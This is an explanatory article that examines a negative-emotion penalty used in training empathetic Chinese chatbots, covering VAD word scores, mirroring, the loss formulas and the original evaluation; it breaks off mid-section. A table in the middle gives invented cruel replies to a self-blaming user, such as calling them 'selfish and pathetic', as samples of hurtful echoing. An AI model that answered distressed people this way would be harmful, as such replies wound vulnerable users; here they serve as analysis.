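# Penalising negative emotion in chatbots' replies to distressed users

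## Why a chatbot trained for empathy may use hurtful words

Empathetic dialogue generation aims to build chatbots that recognise how a user feels and acknowledge it in their replies. Its intended uses include care for the elderly, mental health support and customer service. Developers commonly train these chatbots to match the user's emotion to some degree, on the theory that a good listener does the same. However, the words that best match a despairing message are very negative, and some of them can hurt the user.

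Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022), at Columbia University and the Chinese internet company Baidu, proposed a remedy in *Towards Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogs with Positive Emotion Elicitation*. They added a term to the chatbot's training that discourages very negative words when the user starts out upset. They called it Negative Emotion Regularization, though "negative-emotion penalty" is a plainer name. The penalty acts on the probabilities of single words, so it is hard to follow without knowing how a chatbot chooses one word over another.

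### Word prediction and the loss function

A dialogue model writes its reply one word at a time. (Strictly, it writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the difference hardly matters here.) At each step the model computes a number $h_i$ for every word $i$ in its vocabulary, given the conversation so far. A function called softmax then turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

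$$p_i = \frac{e^{h_i}}{\sum_j e^{h_j}}$$

*Transformers* (Wollowski, 2024), a set of lecture slides on a standard textbook, uses the example "Thanks for all the". The model assigns some probability to "fish" as the next word, and some to every other word in its vocabulary. The program picks either the most likely word or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Softmax, the function that produces the probabilities, never yields exactly zero, so a cruel word always has some probability, and how much depends on training.

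During training, the model processes conversations between people, and a loss function measures how badly it predicts each next word. The loss is the number that training makes as small as possible. For a human reply of $T$ words, $r_1$ to $r_T$, that follows a conversation $c$, the usual loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(r_t \mid c, r_{<t})$$

where $r_{<t}$ stands for the words of the reply before position $t$. If the model gave the person's actual word a probability of 0.5, that word adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.61.

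This formula does not account for kindness. If people in the training conversations met self-pity with contempt one time in five, the loss is lowest when the model does the same one time in five. The loss also does not depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among other words. Suppose the person wrote "You sound exhausted", and two models both gave "exhausted" a probability of 0.5. If one model put most of the remainder on "tired" and the other put it on "pathetic", they would still have the same loss on "exhausted".

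Developers who want to discourage some behaviour that word prediction would allow can add an auxiliary penalty, an extra term with a weight in front of it. Take a point in a reply where 20% of human writers used a certain harsh word, and let $p$ be the probability that the model gives that word. With a penalty of weight $\lambda$ on $p$, the average loss at that point is

$$-0.2 \log p - 0.8 \log(1-p) + \lambda p$$

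With no penalty ($\lambda = 0$), the minimum lies at $p = 0.2$, and the model copies the human rate. A weight of 1 moves the minimum to about 0.106, and a weight of 5 moves it to about 0.034, so the harsh word becomes rarer without disappearing. The model also fits human writing less well, with the prediction part of the loss rising from 0.50 to 0.54 at a weight of 1 and to 0.70 at a weight of 5. Whether the reduction is worth the worse fit depends on how the word was used. The calculation is the same whether the model loses "awful" from the insult "you're awful" or from "that sounds awful", which is a normal way of showing sympathy.

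### Scores for the feeling of a word

A penalty on negative words needs a measure of how negative each word is. One long-standing approach in psychology scores feelings on valence (how pleasant the feeling is), arousal (how excited or active it is) and dominance (how much in control the person is). Researchers usually shorten these to VAD.

Wang and colleagues took their scores from a word list that Saif Mohammad compiled at the National Research Council Canada. *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance* (Mohammad, 2018) describes the method. For valence, online workers saw four words at a time and chose the ones with the most and least positive associations. Workers judged arousal and dominance the same way in separate rounds. Each word appeared in eight different sets of four, and at least six people judged each set. A word's score is the share of times people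 chose it as the highest minus the share of times they chose it as the lowest, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The list covers about 20,000 English words. "Love" and "happy" have a valence of 1.000, while "toxic" has 0.008 and "nightmare" 0.005.

Other researchers have printed a few full sets of scores. *Knowledge Bridging for Empathetic Dialogue Generation* (2020) gives the scores for "nice". *Training A Small Emotional Vision Language Model for Visual Art Comprehension* (2024) gives those for "funeral", and *Dimensional Distribution Emotion State* (Bergeron, Dhossou and colleagues, 2026) gives those for "sadness". The last two papers use a scale from −1 to 1, so their scores are converted here to a scale from 0 to 1.

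| Word | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| nice | 0.930 | 0.442 | 0.650 |
| funeral | 0.073 | 0.380 | 0.393 |
| sadness | 0.052 | 0.288 | 0.164 |

"Funeral" and "sadness" are near the bottom of the valence scale, yet a kind reply to a bereaved person might well contain both. The valence score measures how unpleasant a word's associations are, not how much the word would hurt someone. The other two scores are even less related to hurtfulness. "Napping", for example, has an arousal score of 0.046, near the bottom of the scale, because naps are calm.

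The scores are reliable as measurements of isolated words. When Mohammad randomly split the judgements into two halves and computed scores from each, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.95 for valence and about 0.90 for arousal and dominance. *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025) describes a newer edition with about 55,000 entries, including some 10,000 phrases, scored from −1 to 1.

The emotion of a sentence is harder to detect than that of a single word. In *Sentiment Analysis*, a survey of methods for detecting feeling in text, Mohammad (2020) warns that a sentence's emotion is more than the sum of its words' associations. One example from the survey is "Another Monday, and another week working my tail off", which conveys frustration without an overtly negative word. Negation is also a problem, because a phrase like "was not good" is a complaint that contains a pleasant word. Any penalty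 based on a word list has both problems.

### Mirroring, and how it turns into echoing

The other ingredient is the idea that an empathetic reply should express some of the user's own emotion, which is called mirroring. In *MIME*, Majumder, Hong and colleagues (2020) built a chatbot around this assumption, citing work by the neuroscientist Laurie Carr and colleagues on imitation and empathy in the brain. They argued that a happy message usually calls for a happy reply, but that a reply to an unhappy message should share some of the negative feeling and add some positivity as comfort.

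The chatbot MIME learned from EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of 24,850 conversations in which one person describes a situation and the other responds with empathy. Each conversation carries one of 32 emotion labels. Majumder and colleagues sorted the labels into 13 positive and 19 negative ones, "guided by our intuition". Some of their choices are debatable. They classed "nostalgic" and "anticipating" as negative, and "surprised" as positive, which they concede was often wrong.

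The model first estimates which emotion the user has expressed. It then forms one blend of positive emotions and one of negative emotions, with some randomness so that replies vary. The blend from the same group as the user's emotion mirrors the user's feelings, and the other counterbalances them. A learned gate sets how much each blend contributes, and the resulting mixture influences the choice of words. The training loss is a weighted sum of terms for predicting words, identifying the user's emotion and forming the blends, all with a weight of 1.

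Three people rated MIME's replies to 128 test messages from 1 to 5 for how much emotional understanding they showed. The average was 3.87. It fell to 3.67 with the mirroring step removed, and to 3.14 with the positive and negative groups removed as well. This is reasonable evidence that some mirroring makes a reply seem more empathetic to a bystander. It is weaker evidence about distressed users, because MIME scored only 0.04 higher than MoEL, the best earlier system, on messages with negative emotions, compared with 0.27 higher on messages with positive ones. The raters were also reading other people's conversations, and nobody asked them whether a reply would hurt.

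The printed samples show both mirroring and its absence. When one user admitted being jealous of a friend, a surgeon who earned 200,000 a year, MIME replied "i would be so jealous!", which mirrors the user's emotion literally and is harmless. Another user wrote about a break-up after eight years. MIME replied "oh no! what happened?", while MoEL replied "oh wow, that must have been very exciting!"

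Mirroring becomes harmful when the reply repeats, agrees with or returns the user's hostile or self-blaming language. This echoing is easy to explain if the training measures emotional closeness through words, because word scores don't show who the feeling is directed at. "Painful" in "that sounds painful" and "pathetic" in "you are pathetic" can both bring a reply closer to a miserable user's mood.

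Wang and colleagues identified this weakness in their own system. The guidance term used in its training keeps early replies close to the feeling in the user's first message. They reasoned that the more negative the first message is, the more this term favours negative words at the start of the conversation, and that replies with such words can be "injurious and offensive". At that point in their paper they infer this from the formula and give no count of bad replies, but the inference looks sound. They introduced the negative-emotion penalty to offset this effect.

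### Four bad replies and a good one

Suppose a user writes, "I ruin everything. I forgot my sister's birthday and now she won't pick up." The table shows five invented replies and the words in each that a word list would probably score as unpleasant.

| Kind of reply | Example | Unpleasant words |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the self-blame | "You do. Forgetting her birthday was selfish and pathetic." | forgetting, selfish, pathetic |
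| Retaliating | "And now you're ruining my day with your miserable whining." | ruining, miserable, whining |
| Deepening the gloom | "It's hopeless. People leave, and the misery never ends." | hopeless, misery |
| False cheer | "Cheer up! She'll call tomorrow and everything will be wonderful!" | none |
| A good reply | "That sounds painful, and the silence must make it worse. One missed birthday isn't everything, though. What would you like to say to her?" | painful, worse |

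Agreement and retaliation are echoing in the strict sense, since both turn the user's harsh language back on the user. The gloomy reply mirrors the user's despair without insulting anyone, but so fully that it offers no way out. MIME's method would have added some comfort. The good reply also mirrors the user in its first sentence. It then questions the user's claim that they ruin everything, without scolding them for it.

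A penalty on negative words is meant to discourage the first three replies, but it does so only by making words like "pathetic", "miserable" and "hopeless" less likely. The first reply would be just as cruel if it were shortened to "Yes, you do", which contains no word that a list would mark as unpleasant. The good reply contains "painful" and "worse", so a heavy enough penalty would suppress its sympathetic opening along with the insults.

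The penalty is not meant to prevent false cheer and may even encourage it, because probability taken from negative words has to go to other words, some of them cheerful. Wang and colleagues themselves say that answering a negative statement directly with positive emotion is sometimes inappropriate and even offensive.

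## The negative-emotion penalty, step by step

Since abrupt cheerfulness can backfire, Wang and colleagues wanted their chatbot to stay close to the user's mood at first and steer the conversation in a more positive direction later. They fine-tuned PLATO-2, a Baidu dialogue model with 1.6 billion parameters, on Chinese conversations with a new loss function. This loss adds the guidance term and the negative-emotion penalty to the usual word-prediction term.

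### Measuring the distance from the user's mood

Both added terms treat a word's valence, arousal and dominance as a point in three-dimensional space. Write $o_w$ for the three scores of word $w$. If the user's first message $u_1$ has $|u_1|$ words, and $u_{1,j}$ is the $j$-th of them, the average score of the message is

$$a = \frac{1}{|u_1|}\sum_{j=1}^{|u_1|} o_{u_{1,j}}$$

The reply needs a different kind of average, because a model in training computes probabilities for words without choosing one. Let $s_{t,i}$ be the probability that the model gives to word $w_i$ at position $t$ of the reply, and let $|V|$ be the number of words in its vocabulary. The expected score of the next word is then

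$$m_t = \sum_{i=1}^{|V|} s_{t,i}\, o_{w_i}$$

Suppose the model gives "nice" and "sad" a probability of 50% each. *Dimensional Emotion Detection from Categorical Emotion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2019) lists their scores in Mohammad's word list as (0.930, 0.442, 0.650) for "nice" and (0.225, 0.333, 0.149) for "sad". The expected score is the average of the two, about (0.58, 0.39, 0.40). Training improves a model through many small changes, and this average shifts a little with each one, whereas the score of a single chosen word would stay the same for a while and then jump when the model switched to another word.

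Wang and colleagues define the emotional distance at position $t$ as the straight-line distance between the two averages:

$$ED_t = \lVert a - m_t \rVert_2$$

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared components.

Averaging makes the user's mood look milder than it is. If two words in a ten-word message have the scores of "sadness" and the other eight are exactly neutral, at 0.5 on every scale, the message averages (0.41, 0.46, 0.43). That is only 0.12 away from neutral, while "sadness" itself is 0.60 away. The model could match this average exactly by giving "sadness" a 20% probability at every position and neutral words the rest. So the distance can be zero when the reply is mostly neutral, though gloomy words still have a steady chance of appearing.

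### The guidance term

The guidance term multiplies the emotional distance by a weight that depends on how the conversation started and how far it has gone. An emotion classifier supplies two probabilities, $p(\text{pos}\mid u_1)$ and $p(\text{neg}\mid u_1)$, that the first message is positive or negative. A progress function then tracks the stage of the conversation:

$$f(|C|) = \cos\left(\frac{\pi}{7}|C|\right)$$

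Here $|C|$ is the number of turns so far, and 7 is the maximum that Wang and colleagues allowed. The function falls from 0.90 at one turn to −1 at seven. For a reply of $T$ words, the full guidance term is

$$L_{peg} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[p(\text{pos}\mid u_1)\,ED_t + \big(1-p(\text{pos}\mid u_1)\big)\,f(|C|)\,ED_t\Big]$$

If the user starts out happy, $p(\text{pos}\mid u_1)$ is close to 1, and the term keeps every reply near that mood. If the user starts out unhappy, the progress function determines the term's sign. Early in the conversation the function is positive, so a large distance raises the loss and the model learns to mirror the user. Later it turns negative and a large distance lowers the loss, which trains the model to move away from the user's mood.

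However, unlike the negative-emotion penalty, the guidance term doesn't specify which way replies should move. Wang and colleagues expected later replies to become positive, which makes sense for a very sad user, since most of the available space is in that direction. It makes less sense for a user who starts out neutral, as about half of those in the training conversations did. "Sadness" is 0.60 away from neutral and "nice" only 0.46, so late in such a conversation the guidance term favours "sadness". Only word prediction counteracts this, because the training conversations all end with the user in a good mood.

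### The penalty and the total loss

To offset the guidance term's pull towards hurtful words in early replies, Wang and colleagues added a penalty on "too negative words with too small VAD values". It is the length of the expected score, multiplied by the probability that the first message was negative:

$$L_{ner} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} p(\text{neg}\mid u_1)\,\lVert m_t \rVert_2$$

The total loss combines everything:

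$$L = L_{NLL} + \alpha L_{peg} - \beta L_{ner}$$

$L_{NLL}$ is the ordinary word-prediction loss. Wang and colleagues tried various combinations of the weights and settled on $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 2$.

Because of the minus sign, a longer vector lowers the loss. The scores run from 0 to 1, so (0, 0, 0) is the most unpleasant, most passive and least in-control point. The penalty therefore works as a bonus for moving away from that point.

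Two features of the formula fit its stated purpose poorly. Although Wang and colleagues describe the target as words that are "too negative", the formula has no threshold, so it favours "joy" over "nice" as well as "nice" over "sad". It also depends only on the user's first message, so it gives almost no protection to someone who opens with small talk and mentions a bereavement two messages later.

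### Which term is stronger at each reply

Consider a user whose first message is almost certainly negative, with $p(\text{neg}\mid u_1) = 0.9$ and $p(\text{pos}\mid u_1) = 0.05$. The emotional distance then has a total weight of

$$A = 5\,\big[0.05 + 0.95\,f(|C|)\big]$$

and the length of the expected score has a constant weight of $B = 2 \times 0.9 = 1.8$. If each message counts as one turn, the weights develop like this:

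| Turns so far | Next to write | Progress function | Weight on distance ($A$) | Weight on length ($B$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | chatbot, first reply | 0.90 | 4.53 | 1.8 |
| 2 | user | 0.62 | 3.21 | 1.8 |
| 3 | chatbot, second reply | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.8 |
| 4 | user | −0.22 | −0.81 | 1.8 |
| 5 | chatbot, third reply | −0.62 | −2.71 | 1.8 |
| 6 | user | −0.90 | −4.03 | 1.8 |
| 7 | chatbot, fourth reply | −1.00 | −4.50 | 1.8 |

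At each word, the guidance term and the penalty together contribute $A\lVert a - m\rVert - B\lVert m\rVert$ to the loss. One might expect the best value of $m$ to be some compromise between the user's mood and a more positive one. In fact there is no compromise as long as $A$ is larger than $B$. By the triangle inequality, going from the corner to $m$ directly is never longer than going by way of $a$:

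$$\lVert m\rVert \le \lVert a\rVert + \lVert m-a\rVert$$

Substituting this into the combined contribution gives

$$A\lVert a-m\rVert - B\lVert m\rVert \;\ge\; (A-B)\lVert m-a\rVert - B\lVert a\rVert$$

If $A$ is larger than $B$, the right-hand side is smallest when $m = a$, where the two sides are equal. So on the first reply, these two terms are still lowest when the chatbot mirrors the user exactly, as they would be without the penalty. Wang and colleagues don't make this argument, but it follows from their formulas. For this user, the penalty could change the outcome on the first reply only if $\beta$ were above 5.03.

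The penalty does change how much the loss rises when a reply departs from the user's mood. Moving straight away from the corner raises the loss by 4.53 per unit of distance without the penalty and by 2.73 with it. Moving towards the corner raises the loss more with the penalty, by 6.33 per unit. The next table shows the effect for a user whose message has the same average scores as "sad". Each number is the change in the loss per word when the expected score moves from exact mirroring to the scores on the left.

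| Move to | First reply, no penalty | First reply, with penalty | Second reply, no penalty | Second reply, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neutral (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | +2.16 | +1.37 | +0.62 | −0.17 |
| "nice" | +3.95 | +2.53 | +1.14 | −0.28 |

The signs change at the second reply, when the weight on distance has fallen to 1.31 and the penalty outweighs it. By the third reply, the guidance term itself pushes the reply away from the user's mood, and the penalty adds to that push.

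The model is trained on word prediction throughout. If people in the training conversations often answered sadness with something gentler, word prediction moves the model towards gentler words, and the penalty makes that shift easier. The chatbot's actual first replies therefore need not mirror the user exactly. But the improvement has to come from the human examples, since the added terms don't produce it by themselves.

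The penalty is the weaker force on the first reply, where hurtful mirroring is most likely. First replies also make up much of the training data. The 220,136 conversations that start with a negative message contain 868,658 messages, or about four each. If the speakers took turns, at least half of the chatbot-side replies in them are first replies. The penalty may also take over at the third reply rather than the second if $|C|$ follows the convention Wang and colleagues use when they describe their tests, where they count 20 utterances as 10 turns.

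### Sad words and angry words

The penalty is supposed to act on negative words, but the length of the vector depends on arousal and dominance as much as on valence. An angry word is unpleasant but also high in arousal and often fairly high in dominance, so it can be far from the corner. Mohammad found a correlation of −0.27 between valence and arousal across the word list, meaning that unpleasant words are on average somewhat higher in arousal. The instructions for his 2025 edition include "murderer" as an example of a negative and active word, and "tyrant" as a negative and strong one.

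Invented scores show how badly this could go. An angry word at (0.1, 0.9, 0.6) has a length of 1.09, compared with 0.37 for a sad word at (0.1, 0.3, 0.2) and 0.96 for a calm, kind word at (0.8, 0.2, 0.5). Real scores are a better test, but Park and colleagues give only the valence of "anger" in Mohammad's list (0.167), so full scores for angry words have to come from elsewhere. Hellrich, Buechel and Hahn (2018), in *Modeling Word Emotion in Historical Language*, print entries for "rage" and "relaxed" from an older list by Amy Beth Warriner and colleagues. *Automatically Select Emotion for Response via Personality-affected Emotion Transition* (2021) has scores for whole emotions, based on work by the psychologists James Russell and Albert Mehrabian.

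A word's own length is only a rough guide to its fate, because the penalty takes the length of an average and not the average of the lengths. Calculus gives the exact effect. If $h_i$ is the number that the model computes for word $i$ before softmax, then

$$\frac{\partial \lVert m_t\rVert}{\partial h_i} = s_{t,i}\left(\frac{o_{w_i}\cdot m_t}{\lVert m_t\rVert} - \lVert m_t\rVert\right)$$

The dot means multiplying the matching components of two vectors and adding the results. The penalty makes a word more likely if its vector extends further in the direction of the current average than the average itself does. When the current average is neutral, this happens if the word's three scores add up to more than 1.5.

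The last column below applies this formula to the same upset user, with a neutral current average. The unit is the downward push that word prediction gives any word the person in the training conversation did not write. A value of −1 means the penalty doubles that push, and a value above +1 means the penalty outweighs it.

| Word or emotion | Valence | Arousal | Dominance | Length | Push from the penalty |
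|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mohammad's list* | | | | | |
| joy | 0.980 | 0.824 | 0.794 | 1.51 | +1.14 |
| nice | 0.930 | 0.442 | 0.650 | 1.22 | +0.54 |
| sad | 0.225 | 0.333 | 0.149 | 0.43 | −0.82 |
| sadness | 0.052 | 0.288 | 0.164 | 0.34 | −1.04 |
| *Warriner's list, rescaled* | | | | | |
| relaxed | 0.781 | 0.186 | 0.761 | 1.11 | +0.24 |
| rage | 0.188 | 0.703 | 0.396 | 0.83 | −0.22 |
| *Russell and Mehrabian, rescaled* | | | | | |
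| anger | 0.245 | 0.795 | 0.625 | 1.04 | +0.17 |
| fear | 0.190 | 0.910 | 0.285 | 0.97 | −0.12 |
| sadness | 0.185 | 0.365 | 0.335 | 0.53 | −0.64 |
| *Neutral* | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.87 | 0 |

In these examples the penalty still strongly discourages "sad" and "sadness" but only slightly discourages "rage", and it slightly encourages anger. This is nearly the reverse of what's appropriate for a chatbot that talks to distressed people, since "that's so sad" is an ordinary thing to say to someone in grief and an angry retort isn't. On the first reply to the user whose message averages "sad", moving the expected score to anger even adds less to the loss per word (1.90) than moving it to "nice" (2.53).

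Calm words do better than the invented example suggested. "Relaxed" has a longer vector than "rage" or "anger", because Warriner's raters associated it with being in control. Warm words also do well. *Unifying Emotion Analysis Datasets using Valence Arousal Dominance (VAD)* (Takanami and El-Haj, 2023) gives the scores from Mohammad's list for "love" (1.000, 0.519, 0.673) and "trust" (0.888, 0.547, 0.741), whose lengths are 1.31 and 1.28. The penalty may also work on insults that call the user feeble, since "weak" has the lowest dominance score in the list, at 0.045. But "frail" scores 0.069, and a chatbot for the elderly may well need that word.

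"Joy" is the most extreme case. When the average is neutral, the penalty pushes it up harder than word prediction pushes it down, even at positions where no person in the training data used it, so a penalty on negative words can produce false cheer. On the first reply, the pull towards the user's sad mood more than cancels this effect. From the third reply on, the guidance term pushes in the same direction as the penalty.

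### How far length tracks unpleasantness

The correlations Mohammad reports give a rough idea of how the penalty works across a whole vocabulary, rather than a handful of words. Valence has a correlation of 0.49 with dominance, and arousal has one of 0.30. If the three scores varied equally widely, their sum would have a correlation of 0.89 with dominance, 0.61 with valence and 0.51 with arousal. The penalty would then favour words that suggest power and control most, and pleasant words second. If valence varies more widely than the other two scores, pleasantness has a larger effect than in this estimate.

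Dominance is also the least settled of the three scores. For the 13,915 words in both Mohammad's and Warriner's lists, the valence scores correlate at 0.81, but the dominance scores at only 0.33. A penalty built on Warriner's list could therefore treat many words quite differently.

The instructions to the raters may be part of the problem. Dodds, Alshaabi and colleagues (2021), in *Ousiometrics*, reanalysed Mohammad's list and criticised the descriptions of the two ends of each scale as broad and imprecise. The low end of dominance included "weak", but also "cared-for" and "guided". The low end of arousal included both "sluggishness" and "calmness". When the penalty discourages low scores, it therefore discourages language about being cared for and calm, which comforting replies need, along with language about being weak and sluggish.

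Dodds and colleagues also reject Mohammad's view that valence and dominance are only "slightly correlated". When two scores overlap this much, a straight-line length calculated from them partly counts the same thing twice. Their proposed framework includes scales from gentle to aggressive and from safe to dangerous. These could work better for a penalty on hurtful words, because they would separate angry words from sad ones.

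The formula also depends on where the zero of the scale lies. On the scale from −1 to 1 in Mohammad's 2025 edition, zero is neutral, so a long vector means a strong feeling of any kind. Bergeron and colleagues give scores on such a scale for two words from the original list, with lengths of 1.20 for "sadness" and 0.96 for "contentment". On the original scale, the lengths are 0.34 and 1.32. A developer who used the same formula with the newer scores would train the chatbot to prefer "sadness". The emotional distance in the guidance term doesn't have this problem, because moving the zero doesn't change the distance between two points.

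Unlisted words raise a similar problem. The system in *Training A Small Emotional Vision Language Model for Visual Art Comprehension* gives them scores of (0, 0, 0), which is neutral on its scale from −1 to 1. On the scale from 0 to 1, the same scores would make an unlisted word more negative than "sadness". PLATO-2 has about 30,000 tokens, and the Chinese version of the list has 13,870 distinct words, so at least half of the tokens had no score of their own. Wang and colleagues extended the list to cover them, but they don't explain how in their account of the method.

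The Chinese scores are a further source of error. According to Mohammad's web page for the list, *The NRC Valence, Arousal, and Dominance (NRC-VAD) Lexicon* (2018), the versions in other languages are machine translations of the English words. Mohammad describes the August 2022 translations as markedly better than those of 2018, but warns that some are still wrong. Wang and colleagues probably used the older ones. *Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China* (2024) points out that each translated word keeps the score of its English original. Researchers therefore don't have to reconcile two separately rated lists, but no Chinese speaker rated the Chinese words.

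### A penalty on valence alone

The simplest repair would be to drop arousal and dominance and use only the expected valence. If $v_i$ is the valence of word $i$, the penalty becomes

$$L_{val} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} p(\text{neg}\mid u_1)\sum_{i=1}^{|V|} s_{t,i}\,v_i$$

with the same minus sign in the total loss. A word now becomes more likely if its valence is above the current average and less likely if it is below. The angry and sad words in the invented example both have a valence of 0.1, so the penalty would treat them alike, and the kind word at 0.8 would come out well ahead of both. Moving the zero of the scale would no longer matter either, since it would add the same constant to every average.

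Valence also seems to be the easiest of the three scores to predict for whole sentences. Park and colleagues trained RoBERTa-Large, a language model, to predict people's ratings of sentences. Its best predictions correlated with those ratings at about 0.84 for valence, 0.57 for arousal and 0.54 for dominance. The vector length still weights all three scores equally.

Still, a penalty based only on valence would not single out hurtful words. It would be larger for "sadness" and "funeral" than for "anger", because both have a lower valence. Counting only words with a valence below 0.2 would exempt "sad", but the penalty would still be larger for "funeral" than for "anger".

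### What scores for single words leave out

Wang and colleagues considered measuring emotion with a neural network that processes whole utterances, but they chose word scores because these take less computation and allow control over each word. They also checked that the scores largely agreed with a trained emotion classifier. The scores can still be very wrong on particular sentences, however, and some of those errors matter a great deal in a conversation with someone in distress.

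"You are worthless" and "You are not worthless" have opposite meanings, but "worthless" has the same score in both. The penalty on the word depends only on that score, the word's probability and the current average. If people in the training data used the reassuring sentence, word prediction still supports it, but the penalty works against "worthless" there too.

Negation can also distort the measurement of the user's mood. "Happy" has a valence of 1.000. If the other three words in "I am not happy" count as neutral, the message averages 0.625, which is on the pleasant side. The classifier may correctly label the message as negative and switch the penalty on, while the guidance term pulls the first reply towards a slightly cheerful average.

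An average of word scores also cannot distinguish "They were wrong and you were kind" from "You were wrong and they were kind", although one comforts the user and the other blames them. Nor can it separate a feeling from an event. In his survey of sentiment analysis, Mohammad gives the example of someone saying that the war in Syria has created a refugee crisis. The event is terrible, but the speaker may be a newsreader expressing no feeling. A chatbot that acknowledges a death or an assault likewise has to name something unpleasant, and the penalty treats this like hostility.

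Words with several meanings cause smaller errors. Mohammad contrasts a mother who hugs her daughter with a pipeline that hugs a border. The list has one score for both meanings of "hug". The phrases in the 2025 edition could solve some of these problems, but a penalty that scores each next word separately can't use them directly.

Finally, negative and positive words can cancel out. If the model gives "sadness" and "joy" a probability of 50% each, the expected score is (0.52, 0.56, 0.48), with a length of 0.90. A model that is certain to produce a neutral word scores almost the same, at 0.87, even though the user would see "sadness" or "joy" from the first model and a neutral word from the second. Takanami and El-Haj encounter the same ambiguity when they average the emotions in a sentence. They call both sentences with conflicting feelings and sentences without much feeling "weak emotions".

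The penalty still pushes the probability of "sadness" down in such a mixture. But the penalty score can also improve when "joy" becomes more likely at the expense of neutral words, even if "sadness" remains as likely as before. A better score during training therefore does not prove that the harsh words have gone.

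## How the penalty performed in its original test

Wang and colleagues compared their full loss function with ordinary fine-tuning and with versions that lacked one of the two added terms. The results are fairly good evidence that the full loss makes a chatbot better at cheering up a simulated user, but weak evidence that the penalty makes it less hurtful, because nobody counted the hurtful replies.

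### The training conversations

Wang and colleagues started with 1.2 billion two-person conversations from public Chinese social media. They kept those in which the same person wrote the first and last messages and an emotion classifier rated the last message positive with a probability above 0.9. The classifier also had to give one emotion (negative, neutral or positive) a probability above 0.5 for the first message.

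Further filters removed conversations about renting, job hunting and blind dates, which often end in a "thanks" that has little to do with comfort. They also removed conversations that named particular people, institutions or addresses. The final filter removed conversations with offensive language, to make offensive replies less likely.

Wang and colleagues kept about one conversation in 1,460. The resulting collection, PosEmoDial, has 819,391 conversations, of which 220,136 open with a negative message, 403,507 with a neutral one and 195,748 with a positive one. They removed the user's happy last message from each conversation and trained the model to predict the other person's replies.

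Two of these filters already remove some of the negative emotion that the penalty targets. The offensive-language filter removes insults, and the happy-ending rule indirectly removes some too, since people who are treated with contempt when they are upset seldom finish the conversation in a good mood. PLATO-2 may have learned to write cruel replies in its earlier training, but the fine-tuning data contained few examples of cruelty, so the penalty may have had little left to remove.

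### Simulated users and crowd workers

For the main test, Wang and colleagues wrote 100 opening lines that each described a specific situation. Of these, 33 were negative, 34 neutral and 33 positive. The original PLATO-2 played the user, because they wanted an ordinary user rather than one with emotional training. Each model in turn played the chatbot, and each conversation ran to 20 messages. The models had trained on much shorter conversations, since the average in PosEmoDial is just under four messages.

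Three crowd workers rated 50 of the 100 conversations for each model, and a majority vote decided each rating. They judged whether individual replies were coherent and informative, and whether the conversation as a whole showed successful guidance and empathy. Guidance succeeded if the user moved to a positive mood or stayed in one. A conversation counted as empathetic if the chatbot expressed empathy before guiding the user and the guidance succeeded.

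The comparison included MoEL and MIME, both retrained on PosEmoDial. The numbers in brackets are conversations out of 50, worked out from the published rates.

| Model | Coherent | Informative | Guidance | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoEL | 0.190 | 0.904 | 0.26 (13) | 0.26 (13) |
| MIME | 0.228 | 0.892 | 0.30 (15) | 0.14 (7) |
| PLATO-2, original | 0.934 | 0.974 | 0.32 (16) | 0.26 (13) |
| PLATO-2, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.916 | 0.954 | 0.46 (23) | 0.38 (19) |
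| PLATO-2, full loss | 0.946 | 0.962 | 0.70 (35) | 0.62 (31) |

The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, because both models learned from the same conversations. On each measure, the model trained with the full loss did better by 12 conversations out of 50. Wang and colleagues give no error bars, but if the two sets of 50 conversations are independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for either gain runs from about 5 to 43 percentage points. So the improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

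Most of the empathy gain comes from the guidance gain, because only successful conversations could score for empathy. The workers found empathy in 19 of 23 successful conversations (83%) with ordinary fine-tuning and in 31 of 35 (89%) with the full loss. If the second rate had also been 83%, the full loss would have scored 29, so about ten of the twelve extra conversations come from the higher number of successes. The scoring rule also suits grief poorly, because a chatbot that listened kindly to a bereaved user without lifting their mood would get zero for empathy.

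Wang and colleagues report that the chatbot showed empathy first in 81% of successful conversations across all five models. They take this as support for the idea that a chatbot should empathise before it encourages. But the scoring rule set empathy to zero in every failed conversation, so there is no measured rate for failed conversations to compare with the 81%. MoEL's results also raise doubts about what the workers counted as empathy. Fewer than one in five of its replies were coherent, yet the workers found empathy in all 13 of its successful conversations.

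The most important omission for judging the penalty is a breakdown of results by the user's opening mood. The penalty is nearly inactive when the user starts out happy, and a chatbot could succeed in those conversations just by not spoiling the mood. If the random selection matched the full set, only 16 or 17 of the 50 rated conversations per model had a negative opening. The overall success rates don't show how many of the extra successes came from the conversations with negative openings.

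The full loss at least did not harm the quality of the writing. On a separate test set of about 5,000 examples, single-word overlap with the human replies fell slightly, from 7.02% to 6.87%, as one would expect with any auxiliary penalty. The share of distinct word pairs rose from 44.5% to 47.2%.

That second number is reassuring because word scores had made an earlier chatbot repetitive. *An Affect-Rich Neural Conversational Model with Biased Attention and Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss* (2018) reports that early versions of the chatbot kept producing words with extreme scores. Its developers limited every score to between 3 and 7 on a scale from 1 to 9, or 0.25 to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The negative-emotion penalty favours extreme words like "joy", so it could have caused the same problem, but the diversity figures show no sign of it.

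### Automatic scores that use the same word list

The crowd workers never saw replies from the models with one term removed from the loss function. For those models, Wang and colleagues relied on two automatic scores calculated from Mohammad's word list, which is also the basis of the loss function.

The guidance score measures the words of the simulated user in the second half of the conversation. Let $q_d$ be their average on scale $d$ (valence, arousal or dominance), and $\bar{o}_d$ an overall average for that scale. The score is then

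$$G = \sum_{d} (q_d - \bar{o}_d)$$

The empathy score compares the user's opening message, with average $a_d$, with the chatbot's replies in the first half, with average $g_d$:

$$E = -\sum_{d} |a_d - g_d|$$

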